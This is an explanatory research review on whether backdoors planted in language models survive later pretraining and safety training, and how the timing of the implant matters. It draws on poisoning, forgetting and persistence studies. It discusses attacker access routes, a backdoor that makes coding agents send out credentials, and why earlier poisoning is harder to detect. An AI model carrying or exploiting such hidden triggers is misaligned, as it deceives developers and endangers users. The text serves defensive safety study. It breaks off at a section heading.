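# When a Backdoor Enters Training: How Timing Affects Its Survival Through Later Pretraining and Safety Training

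## What are the stages of training, and where can an implant enter?

A large language model learns its behaviour from data, over several stages of training that together take weeks or months. Someone who can alter the data or the training run can teach the model a behaviour that its developer neither wants nor knows about. An *implant* is any behaviour that someone trains into a model deliberately and covertly. The main kind is the *backdoor*, which appears only when the input contains a particular pattern.

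Training usually continues after an implant enters. The developer trains the model on more text, then turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Any of these steps can weaken the implant, so its chance of reaching users depends partly on when it entered. An early implant may be followed by trillions of words of clean text, while a late one is followed by only the last few stages.

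### The training pipeline

At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data. An algorithm then calculates how to change the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve those predictions, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The *learning rate* sets how far they move. Developers usually raise it from zero in a short warm-up and lower it towards the end of a stage, so late steps make finer changes than early ones.

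Most commercial developers publish few of these settings. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models, and the institute released the data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The figures below are for the 7-billion-weight version that reasons step by step before answering.

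| Stage | Data | Scale | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mid-training | Selected high-quality text, maths and code problems, questions with answers | 100 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | 50 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
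| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million prompts with example responses | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse responses | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸, falling |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts with a way to score the answer | 1,400 steps | 1 × 10⁻⁶, constant |

*Pretraining* is by far the longest stage. The model reads text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The Olmo 3 run takes roughly 1.4 million steps, each covering about 4.2 million tokens. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Before filtering, the developers' pool held 252.6 billion documents, of which a person could read only a tiny fraction.

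*Mid-training* is a short stage that keeps the same prediction task but uses deliberately selected data: the best of the pretraining text, worked problems, and some examples of instructions and reasoning that prepare the model for later stages. The learning rate jumps to about seven times its value at the end of pretraining, falls to zero, and rises again for the extension to long documents. Across the whole pipeline, the rate rises and falls repeatedly rather than declining steadily.

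Mid-training is a separate stage that begins after pretraining ends, whereas *partway through pretraining* means a point within that long first stage. An implant that enters halfway through Olmo 3's pretraining is followed by about 3 trillion tokens of next-token training, while one that enters at the start of mid-training is followed by 150 billion, about a twentieth as many.

*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses two responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse, compared with a frozen copy of the model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is an older method with a similar aim. Developers first train a separate reward model on people's preferences,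 then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) on checkable tasks doesn't use human preferences. The Olmo 3 model makes eight attempts at each prompt, and a program checks the mathematical answer or runs the code. For open-ended chat, which a program can't check this way, another model scores the responses.

*Safety training* is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well. It isn't always a separate stage. In Olmo 3, much of it is in the SFT data, where three safety datasets supply about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4%. Backdoor experiments often treat safety training as a separate stage after all other training, which makes its effect easier to isolate than in a real pipeline.

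*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence for another open model, which has 16 billion weights. The model was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 100 billion. It then went through SFT, preference training on 150,000 pairs and 1,400 steps of RL on instruction following, before a final stage merged the result back into the main model. The team reused several of the Olmo 3 datasets, which helps explain the resemblance. During pretraining, Olmo 3's learning rate follows a modified cosine curve and starts to fall soon after the warm-up, whereas Instella-MoE's stays at its peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run and falls only in the last phase.

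### What a backdoor is, and how researchers measure one

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to German after a specific short phrase. The phrase is the *trigger*, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. The switch to German is the *target behaviour*. The documents that teach the model to link the two are the *poison*.

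Three measurements describe how well such a backdoor works. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, here by responding in English. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the same share for inputs with a phrase that resembles the trigger. Suppose a model switches to German on 95 of 100 prompts with the trigger, on none of 100 ordinary prompts, and on 20 of 100 prompts with a lookalike phrase. Its ASR is 95%, its clean accuracy 100% and its near-trigger accuracy 80%. A near-trigger accuracy of 80% is a weakness for the attacker, because a tester could set off the backdoor without knowing the exact phrase. Clean accuracy does not measure whether the model answers questions correctly, which researchers check separately with ordinary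 benchmarks.

Souly and colleagues chose a switch to German because a sudden change of language is abnormal at every stage of training, so they could follow it from one checkpoint to the next. The backdoor that worries people most makes a model comply with harmful requests, but nobody can measure it during pretraining. A model fresh from pretraining continues harmful text as readily as any other text, with or without a trigger. The trigger makes a difference only once safety training has taught the model to refuse.

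ASR figures from different studies are often not comparable, one reason being that studies differ in how many attempts they allow. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if the target behaviour appears in any of them. They also report the rate for a single response. If each response shows the behaviour independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², so a backdoor that works 5% of the time has a 32-response ASR of 81%. The 32-response measure makes sense for a deployed agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, because the agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-response rate shows more directly how much of a backdoor later training has removed.

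The other reason is the behaviour itself. Several studies use a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which they detect through *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, count a response as gibberish when a separate model gives it a perplexity above 100, and report the percentage of responses that qualify. Instead of a percentage, Souly and colleagues report how much the trigger raises perplexity, and treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

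Some implants have no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to favour one product over a rival, or to hold a false belief about geography, whenever the topic came up. Such an implant affects every user who asks about the topic. It has no ASR in the strict sense, and a tester can find it without a secret phrase.

### Two moments of entry

In the first case, poisoned data introduces the implant during a limited stretch partway through pretraining. Pretraining then continues on clean data, followed by mid-training and post-training. In the second case, someone fine-tunes the implant into a model that has finished pretraining, and safety training follows immediately. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024).

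Different people could implant a backdoor at different stages. Someone who publishes text on the web can get it into pretraining data without inside access to the developer. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to coincide with the snapshots that developers use to build their corpora. This attacker controls the text but not when the model trains on it. Post-training data are harder to reach from outside because developers curate them privately, though Souly and colleagues point out that the data often come from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

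Choosing when to insert the implant requires more access. A person with temporary access to a training site could alter the training data for a few hours or days, which is the clearest example of the first case. An insider could do the same, or could wait and tamper with the finished model. A supplier of model weights fits the second case if it delivers a model that already contains the implant and the customer then adds its own safety training. If the customer instead resumes pretraining on its own text, the situation is closer to the first case.

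Zhang and colleagues doubt that an attacker could realistically gain access between pretraining and safety training. That doubt is fair for an outsider who can only publish documents, but much less convincing for an insider or a weight supplier, for whom this is a natural time to act.

### Scattered and concentrated poison

Most of the many papers on "pretraining poisoning" do not test the first case, because they scatter the poison at random through the entire run. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with models of up to 7 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues did it in their main experiments with models of up to 13 billion. Hu and colleagues did it in October 2026 with models of up to 4 billion, which they then put through clean SFT, DPO and RL following the Olmo 3 pattern. This design suits the attacker these researchers have in mind, who publishes on the web and cannot choose the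 order of the data.

It is of little use for studying the moment of insertion, though, because scattered poison enters throughout the run. On average, half of it arrives in the second half of pretraining, and some arrives almost at the end. If *n* documents fall at random positions, the expected share of the run that remains after the last of them is 1/(*n* + 1). With 250 documents, one of the quantities that Souly and colleagues used, that is 0.4%. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so it would typically have seen about 1 billion tokens of clean text after its last poisoned document. Throughout the run, new poisoned documents also reinforced whatever the clean text between them had weakened. These experiments can therefore show whether a backdoor learned during pretraining survives post-training, but not whether one learned early survives the rest of pretraining.

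Testing the effect of timing requires concentrating the poison in one part of training. Souly and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments of this type on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Because Pythia's creators saved checkpoints throughout its training, the team could restart the run at a chosen point and insert poison there. They compared starting after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of a 143,000-batch run. In the original schedule, the first starting point leaves about three quarters of pretraining and the last leaves less than 1%.

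### What changes with the moment

Moving an implant from one point in training to another changes several things at once, including the *dose*, the amount of poison the model sees. Researchers report dose in different units, which can make similar attacks look different. Souly and colleagues use 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. Hu and colleagues poison up to 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), more than 200 times as much text. Dose can also be measured in gradient steps. Ten batches made up entirely of poison affect ten steps, whereas the same documents spread one to a batch would affect thousands. An attacker with brief access to a run can poison only a few steps, however many documents they have.

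The *learning rate at insertion* depends on the schedule as well as on how far training has progressed. About 2.5 trillion tokens into its run, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model was training at a little over half its peak rate. A model on Instella-MoE's schedule would still be at its full peak rate well past halfway through its run. A higher rate makes each poisoned batch move the weights further, but it has the same effect on later clean batches. To account for this, Souly and colleagues ran their comparison of starting points twice, once with the same low rate throughout and once with the rate the original schedule prescribed at each point.

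Insertion points differ most in the *amount and kind of later training*. After an insertion halfway through pretraining, an Olmo 3 model would go through about 700,000 more steps in pretraining alone. Its DPO stage lasts about 1,200 steps, with a peak learning rate nearly 4,000 times lower than in pretraining. An early implant therefore goes through far more training, but most of it is on ordinary text that never contains the trigger and is unrelated to the target behaviour. Safety training is brief but may deal directly with what the implant makes the model do.

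## Why would later training erase a hidden behaviour, and why might it not?

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of weights. Training on something new changes those weights and can damage what the network learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This is the main reason to expect later training to remove an implant, even when the developer doesn't know it exists.

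### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is older than language models. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), which checked that models still handled ordinary sentences after learning an invented verb, cites McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and French (1999) on this problem. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve the number one, then on sums that involve two. As the network learned to add two, it lost the ability to add one.

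Each training step reduces the model's prediction error, called the *loss*. The loss's *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A step moves the weights against the gradient, which is computed only from the current batch. If an old skill depends on a certain weight being high and the new batch pushes that weight down, the skill gets worse. Old examples would push the weight back up only if they kept appearing in training.

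A common remedy for forgetting is therefore replay, which mixes old data, or imitations of it, into the new. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) has the model generate the replay data itself. Training reinforces grammar and common facts even without replay, because nearly every batch of text contains them, but it no longer reinforces a backdoor once the poisoned data ends.

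Training on new data rarely works against old knowledge in every weight. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the gradients for old and new data weight by weight. The new data pushed 50–75% of the weights in a direction that harmed old knowledge and the other 25–50% in a direction that helped it, but the help was generally not enough to make up for the harm.

### What one clean step does to a backdoor

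The same comparison of gradients works for a single backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to coding agents with a backdoor that makes them send out a credentials file.

Let *B* be the backdoor loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the target behaviour when the trigger is present. A loss of 0 means certainty, and a loss of 0.69 means a probability of 50%. Let *b* be the gradient of this loss and *c* the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to

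θ′ = θ − η*c*.

For a small change *d* in the weights, the backdoor loss changes by about *b* · *d*, where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. Here *d* is −η*c*, so

*B*(θ′) ≈ *B*(θ) − η(*b* · *c*).

Suppose a model has only two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.50 (a probability of 61%), a backdoor gradient *b* = (2, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1. Three different clean batches would have these effects:

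| Clean gradient *c* | *b* · *c* | New backdoor loss | Probability of target behaviour | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 | 45% | Erodes it |
| (1, 2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.50 | 61% | Leaves it alone |
| (1, −1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 82% | Strengthens it |

None of these batches needs to contain the trigger. With the gradient (−2, −1), the change to one weight helps the backdoor slightly, but the change to the other harms it more, so the step weakens the backdoor overall.

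The formula suggests that two properties should help a backdoor survive. The first is *strength*, which Zhan and colleagues define as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss *B* before clean training starts, with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. The second is *gradient compatibility*, which is *b* · *c* divided by the length of *b*. It is negative when clean training erodes the backdoor and positive when clean training reinforces it. Its values in the example are −1.34, 0 and 1.34.

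Ordinary backdoors had negative compatibility at all three model sizes the team tested: −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. This fits the steep fall in attack success during clean SFT. The team then compared variants of one backdoored model, drawing one response per prompt. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after clean SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

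This is good evidence that both properties are associated with survival, but it does not cleanly separate their effects, because the team could hold one property only approximately constant while varying the other. The team says it has not resolved each property's independent causal contribution.

The formula is reliable only for one small step because both gradients change as the weights move. The clean SFT stage in these experiments lasted 3,000 steps, and ASR fluctuated during it instead of falling steadily. A gradient measured at the start of SFT also does not predict the effect of later RL.

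The first-order formula is also least informative for the strongest backdoors. Before clean training, the 7-billion-weight model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a backdoor loss of about 0.00002. A loss cannot fall below zero, so this one is almost at its minimum, where its gradient is close to zero. The first-order term is therefore almost zero whatever the clean data contains, which leaves the second-order term. That term depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the current weights.

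### Why clean data may miss the backdoor, or hit it

A weight contributes to *b* · *c* only if it has a non-zero entry in both gradients. Clean text without the trigger gives no gradient to at least one part of the backdoor. A language model looks up each input token in a table of *input embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the tokens. If a rare trigger token never appears in a batch, its row in the table gets no gradient. The row can still shrink through *weight decay*, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step, though some developers exempt embeddings from it.

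Elsewhere in the model, the overlap between later gradients and the backdoor may be small because there are so many weights. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. Real gradients are far from random, since processing any text uses some of the same parts of the model, but there is no particular reason to expect gradients from unrelated text to push against a backdoor.

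On the output side, the model predicts the next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary with a second table, the *output embeddings*. Each training step raises the score of the token that actually comes next and lowers all the others, including tokens that never occur in the data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, showed how this tiny downward push can have a large effect. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a push that always goes the same way produces a nearly full-sized step even when it is very weak. With Adam's default settings, a steady gradient of one ten-millionth still gives about 91% of a full step.

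The team trained six models on Korean text and held different groups of weights fixed to see which weight changes made the models forget English and code. Fixing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to rare tokens, prevented 31–51% of the forgetting in five of the six models. The sixth broke down at its normal learning rate. Fixing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

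A result from Han and colleagues suggests that later training can weaken a backdoor more easily through its target behaviour than through its trigger, although they did not study backdoors. For the backdoor that switches a model from English to German, clean training on English alone would never change the input embedding of a rare trigger word, but it would steadily lower the scores of German words. Ordinary web text contains enough German to prevent this, so the effect should be weak during broad pretraining and strongest when later training uses a narrow vocabulary.

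Forgetting can also happen by other routes. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions instead of Korean, most of the forgetting they could locate was in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), a comparison of twenty leading models from mid-2026, places the damage in early attention heads and in the middle and later feed-forward layers. The disagreement may come partly from the training data and partly from the method. The comparison tracked which parts of the model changed, whereas Han and colleagues prevented changes and measured what this preserved.

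Clean data erodes a backdoor more when it shares a format or task with the poisoned data. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the clean examples were coding sessions in the same format as the poisoned ones. Each taught the model to issue an ordinary command in a situation that differed from the triggered one by little more than a single comment, so the model could easily carry that behaviour over to the triggered situation. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found similar erosion in models that control robots. After clean fine-tuning on related tasks, three existing types of backdoor had average ASRs of only 8%, 27% and 32%, based on how far the trigger reduces task success. Both teams also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor more persistent.

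Safety training can go further and oppose the target behaviour itself. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis by Cao and colleagues of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In the backdoors they examined, the model processed harmful requests in much the same way with or without the trigger, so training it to refuse those without the trigger also overwrote the backdoor. The same training would have had less effect on the backdoor if the model had processed the two kinds of request very differently.

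### How far each stage can move the weights

Whether later training erases a hidden behaviour depends on how long the pull lasts as well as its size, and stages differ enormously in length. Adam usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so the number of steps times the learning rate gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight could move if every step went in the same direction. The table compares different kinds of models, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

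| Later training | Steps | Learning rate | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of Olmo 3's pretraining | About 700,000 | At least 3 × 10⁻⁵ | More than 20 |
| Clean SFT by Zhan and colleagues | 3,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 |
| Olmo 3's RL | 1,400 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0014 |
| Olmo 3's DPO | About 1,200 | At most 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 |
| RL by Zhan and colleagues | 150 | At most 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00008 |

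The clean SFT stage could move a weight about 2,000 times as far as the RL stage that followed it, which is probably one reason RL left most of the remaining attack success in place. Half of a pretraining run could move a weight over a hundred times farther than the SFT stage could.

In practice, weights move much less than the ceiling, because successive steps partly cancel. Updates that push in the same direction in every batch add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random updates add up only in proportion to the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many steps produce ten times the drift. A long period of further pretraining can therefore weaken a backdoor if the data conflicts with it very slightly but consistently, or if enough noise accumulates, even when no single batch has a noticeable effect.

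The learning rate also affects which solution training finds. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights at different rates and compared them once they fitted the new data equally well. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the originals. If the same holds in pretraining, its higher rates should cause more forgetting for a given amount of new learning than the lower rates of post-training.

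Training on new data can weaken a backdoor more than repeating old data, because a model that already fits its examples gets little gradient from seeing them again. Zhan and colleagues' 3,000 SFT steps covered 5,000 coding sessions nearly five times. Another 3,100 steps on the same sessions lowered ASR only from 20% to 17%. Starting from about that point, 3,100 steps on sessions from new tasks lowered it to 2%. The new sessions were failed attempts at their tasks while the old ones were successful, so novelty may not explain the whole difference. Pretraining supplies mostly new text at every step, but far less of it resembles the situation in which the backdoor acts.

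### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

Some researchers argue that pretraining has a more lasting effect on a model than later training does, which would make a backdoor implanted during pretraining more likely to survive than one added afterwards. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term *elasticity* for a model's tendency to return, after further fine-tuning, to the behaviour it had after pretraining.

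Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Under their theorem, if a model has learned from a large dataset and a small one, and someone then adds a little new data, its fit to the small dataset worsens faster than its fit to the large one, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one.

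The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In one, the team saved checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Returning to an earlier state was consistently easier. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on general instructions, the training loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. In another experiment, the team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples lost that behaviour faster. The behaviour also declined more steeply in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

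These results show that a little fine-tuning can undo earlier fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, because training on the opposite behaviour pushes the model back directly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) provide a better test in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They taught models to give safe answers, then fine-tuned them on general instructions unrelated to safety. Safety still declined, and it declined fastest in the models that had learned from the least varied answers. Models fine-tuned to misbehave also returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data.

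One reason, according to their theory, is that narrower behaviours revert more strongly. A behaviour is *narrow* if the model puts most of its probability on a few responses. Most backdoors have a narrow target behaviour, such as one fixed command, which suggests that they should fade quickly. In the same equations, however, reversion also depends on how much training in one context changes the model's output in another. If training on clean contexts has little effect on the output in triggered ones, the backdoor reverts only weakly. This effect of one context on another is the same overlap that determines the sign and size of *b* · *c*.

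Ji and colleagues' theorem is even less informative about when an implant should enter. It describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so their order has no effect. It also assumes that the new data is much smaller than either of the older datasets, whereas the clean training data after an implant is usually far larger than the poison. Its predictions for an early implant are also contradictory, because the poison strongly resists later training if it is counted as part of the pretraining data, but hardly resists at all if it is counted as a separate dataset of a few hundred documents. The team did not test elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

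### Does longer pretraining make a model fragile?

Other work suggests that long pretraining makes what a model learned during it easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was 2–3% worse on several benchmarks.

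To find out why, the team trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more harm the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A mathematical analysis of a simple linear network gives one explanation. A network that trains longer learns additional, finer features of the data, so a later change has more to damage. The team did not find the effect on final performance in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

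The real cause may be the fall in learning rate towards the end of pretraining, as Rofin and colleagues suggest, rather than the number of tokens. Large steps tend to push a model out of regions where the loss curves steeply, while small steps let it settle there. Later changes to the weights then do more damage than changes of the same size would in a flatter region. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, the damage from fine-tuning jumped just where the pretraining learning rate began to fall, though the team accepts that this evidence is correlational. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the explanation with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. Shortening the final decay, raising the peak learning rate or steering training towards flatter regions each gave a better balance between learning and forgetting.

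Elasticity and fragility both imply that longer pretraining should make a late backdoor easier to remove. Under elasticity, the pull back to pretraining is stronger, while under fragility, any further training disturbs the model more. Their predictions differ for an early backdoor. If it counts as part of what pretraining taught, elasticity implies that it will be hard to remove in post-training. Fragility implies that post-training will damage it along with other pretrained knowledge, and more so after a long pretraining run.

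The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Ji and colleagues measured whether one trait, such as safety, returned to its starting level, while Springer and colleagues measured how much general ability the model lost. A model can return to its old way of answering and still get more answers wrong.

Fragility might explain one of the results for elasticity. To vary the amount of pretraining, Ji and colleagues used checkpoints of TinyLlama at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The learning rate fell over that run, so the later checkpoints may have reacted faster to fine-tuning because they were more sensitive. The evidence for fragility is better controlled, since Springer and colleagues trained their small models separately and lowered the learning rate to zero in each run. But neither group tested a backdoor, and an average loss of 2% on benchmarks is weak evidence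 about whether one strongly learned association would survive.

### Erasure and suppression

A backdoor may stop working because the weights no longer hold the link between the trigger and the target behaviour, which is called *erasure*. In *suppression*, the behaviour stops appearing but the weights still hold the link, so the behaviour can return.

ASR alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose clean training lowers the probability of the target behaviour to 1 in 1,000. Sampling one response to each of 100 triggered prompts will most likely not produce it. A model that never had the backdoor might give the same response a probability of 1 in a trillion. Both models score 0%, but their backdoor losses are about 7 and 28, and a much smaller change would make the first model misbehave.

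Reversing a behaviour can leave traces of it in a model's weights that do not show up in its score. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before they had learned it, and then taught it again. Models with more of the original training relearned it faster, although all of them started from roughly the same score. The result held for safe answers, misbehaviour, and positive or negative reviews. Textbook descriptions often equate forgetting with erasure, which these experiments show is too simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that new updates physically overwrite the old knowledge and that only retraining can bring it back.

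Some forgetting looks more like real overwriting. Han and colleagues prevented a third to a half of the forgetting by freezing certain output embeddings during training, but editing the same embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%.

Relearning speed is a useful test for researchers, who can compare a cleaned model with one that never had the implant. The test is harder to use for a developer who knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. It also requires new poisoned data, so it doesn't show that an implant would return by itself, though some experiments with late backdoors have found that suppressed backdoors can.

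DPO and RL at the learning rates in the table change each weight very little, so if a backdoor disappears during those stages, it has probably been suppressed rather than erased. Erasure is much more plausible over hundreds of thousands of pretraining steps.

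## How fast does an implant fade when honest pretraining continues?

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a half-trained model, resumed training on clean text and measured how the attack success rate fell. Their runs cover only a few per cent of the training that would normally have followed, so the best evidence for longer periods comes from studies of ordinary memorised text. Several teams have inserted book passages, invented facts or whole batches of data at known points in pretraining, then tracked how well the model retained them over billions of tokens.

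### A backdoor planted at the halfway point

The team started from a checkpoint of Pythia, a model family from 2023, saved after 71,000 of its 143,000 training batches. They restored the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, so that training would continue much as it originally had. They then mixed in poisoned text that taught the switch from English to German. They ran three versions, which differed in how many poisoned samples a batch contained and how often such batches came. Once a version's ASR (here, the single-response rate) had levelled off near 100%, they stopped adding poison and trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps.

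ASR declined slowly in all three versions, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues take this to mean that persistence isn't one-dimensional. A single number, such as a half-life, could not rank these backdoors correctly at every point. They also decline to say which features of the poisoning made a backdoor last, because three settings are too few to tell.

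The crossing curves are less surprising given that ASR cannot rise above 100%. A backdoor that works with probability 99% and one that works with probability 99.999% look the same in a test of a few hundred prompts, but their losses are about 0.01 and 0.00001, a thousandfold difference. If the weaker backdoor also conflicts less with clean text, its ASR will start to drop sooner because it has less margin, but it may still end up higher. Zhan and colleagues' two properties, strength and gradient compatibility, would produce this pattern, though nobody measured either in the Pythia runs.

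The clean training runs were short compared with the pretraining they represent. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,700 steps cover 3.6 billion tokens. The original schedule had 72,000 steps, or 151 billion tokens, left after the halfway point. The clean training therefore covers about 2.4% of that second half, and even 3,000 steps cover only 4.2%. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive the first few billion tokens of clean text, but any claim about the other 95% or so of the second half is extrapolation.

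### Poison just before the end

In a separate run, the team took the checkpoint at step 142,000, near the end of pretraining, and trained it on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean data for the remaining 995 or so steps. ASR fell approximately in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The backdoor still worked some of the time when the run finished, although only 5 of about 143,000 batches had contained any poison.

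Near-trigger accuracy, by contrast, quickly rose back to almost 100% during clean training. The poisoning had taught the model to switch to German after some phrases that only resembled the trigger, and clean text apparently removed this behaviour sooner than the link to the exact phrase. The model also scored within one percentage point of its clean counterpart on all eight benchmarks the team ran.

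Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has a reason to poison earlier in the run, because the backdoor becomes harder to detect as clean training continues. Clean pretraining both weakens a backdoor and hides it, and in this run it hid the backdoor much faster than it weakened it.

### What logarithmic decay would imply over half a run

Logarithmic decay means that every tenfold increase in the number of clean steps costs the same amount of ASR. If *s* is that amount and the ASR at some early step *t*₀ is known, then

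ASR(*t*) = ASR(*t*₀) − *s* · log₁₀(*t*/*t*₀).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a backdoor's ASR is 90% after 10 clean steps and 60% after 1,000. ASR has fallen 30 percentage points over two factors of ten, so *s* is 15 points. Step 72,000, the end of the Pythia run, is 3.86 factors of ten past step 10, so the predicted ASR there is 90 − 15 × 3.86, or about 32%. If the same trend continued, ASR would reach zero only after 10 million steps, far longer than any of the pretraining runs described here.

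If the decay is logarithmic, a short experiment is more informative than its share of the run suggests, because on a log scale the first 1,700 steps cover about two thirds of the distance from step 1 to step 72,000. But two measurements, or even a smooth curve over 1,000 steps, are also consistent with other decay shapes. The table projects the same hypothetical backdoor forward under three assumptions.

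| Assumed shape | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Step 72,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: each tenfold increase in steps removes the same number of points | 90% | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Power law: each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of what is left | 90% | 73% | 60% | 41% |
| Exponential: each step removes the same fraction of what is left | 90% | 87% | 60% | Effectively 0% |

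A measurement at step 100 would rule out the exponential curve but could hardly distinguish between the other two. Even a well-established logarithmic curve might not continue, because the main process in the first thousand steps may no longer be the main one after fifty thousand. A slow exponential loss, too small to detect early on, could eventually eliminate the backdoor.

The slope measured in the late Pythia run probably understates forgetting after an earlier insertion. The learning rate had reached its lowest point by then, so each clean step moved the weights less than a clean step halfway through the run would have. And because ASR saturates, a strong backdoor could lose most of its margin with no visible change in ASR, then fail fairly abruptly. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would then greatly overestimate how long the backdoor lasts.

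### How quickly models forget invented facts

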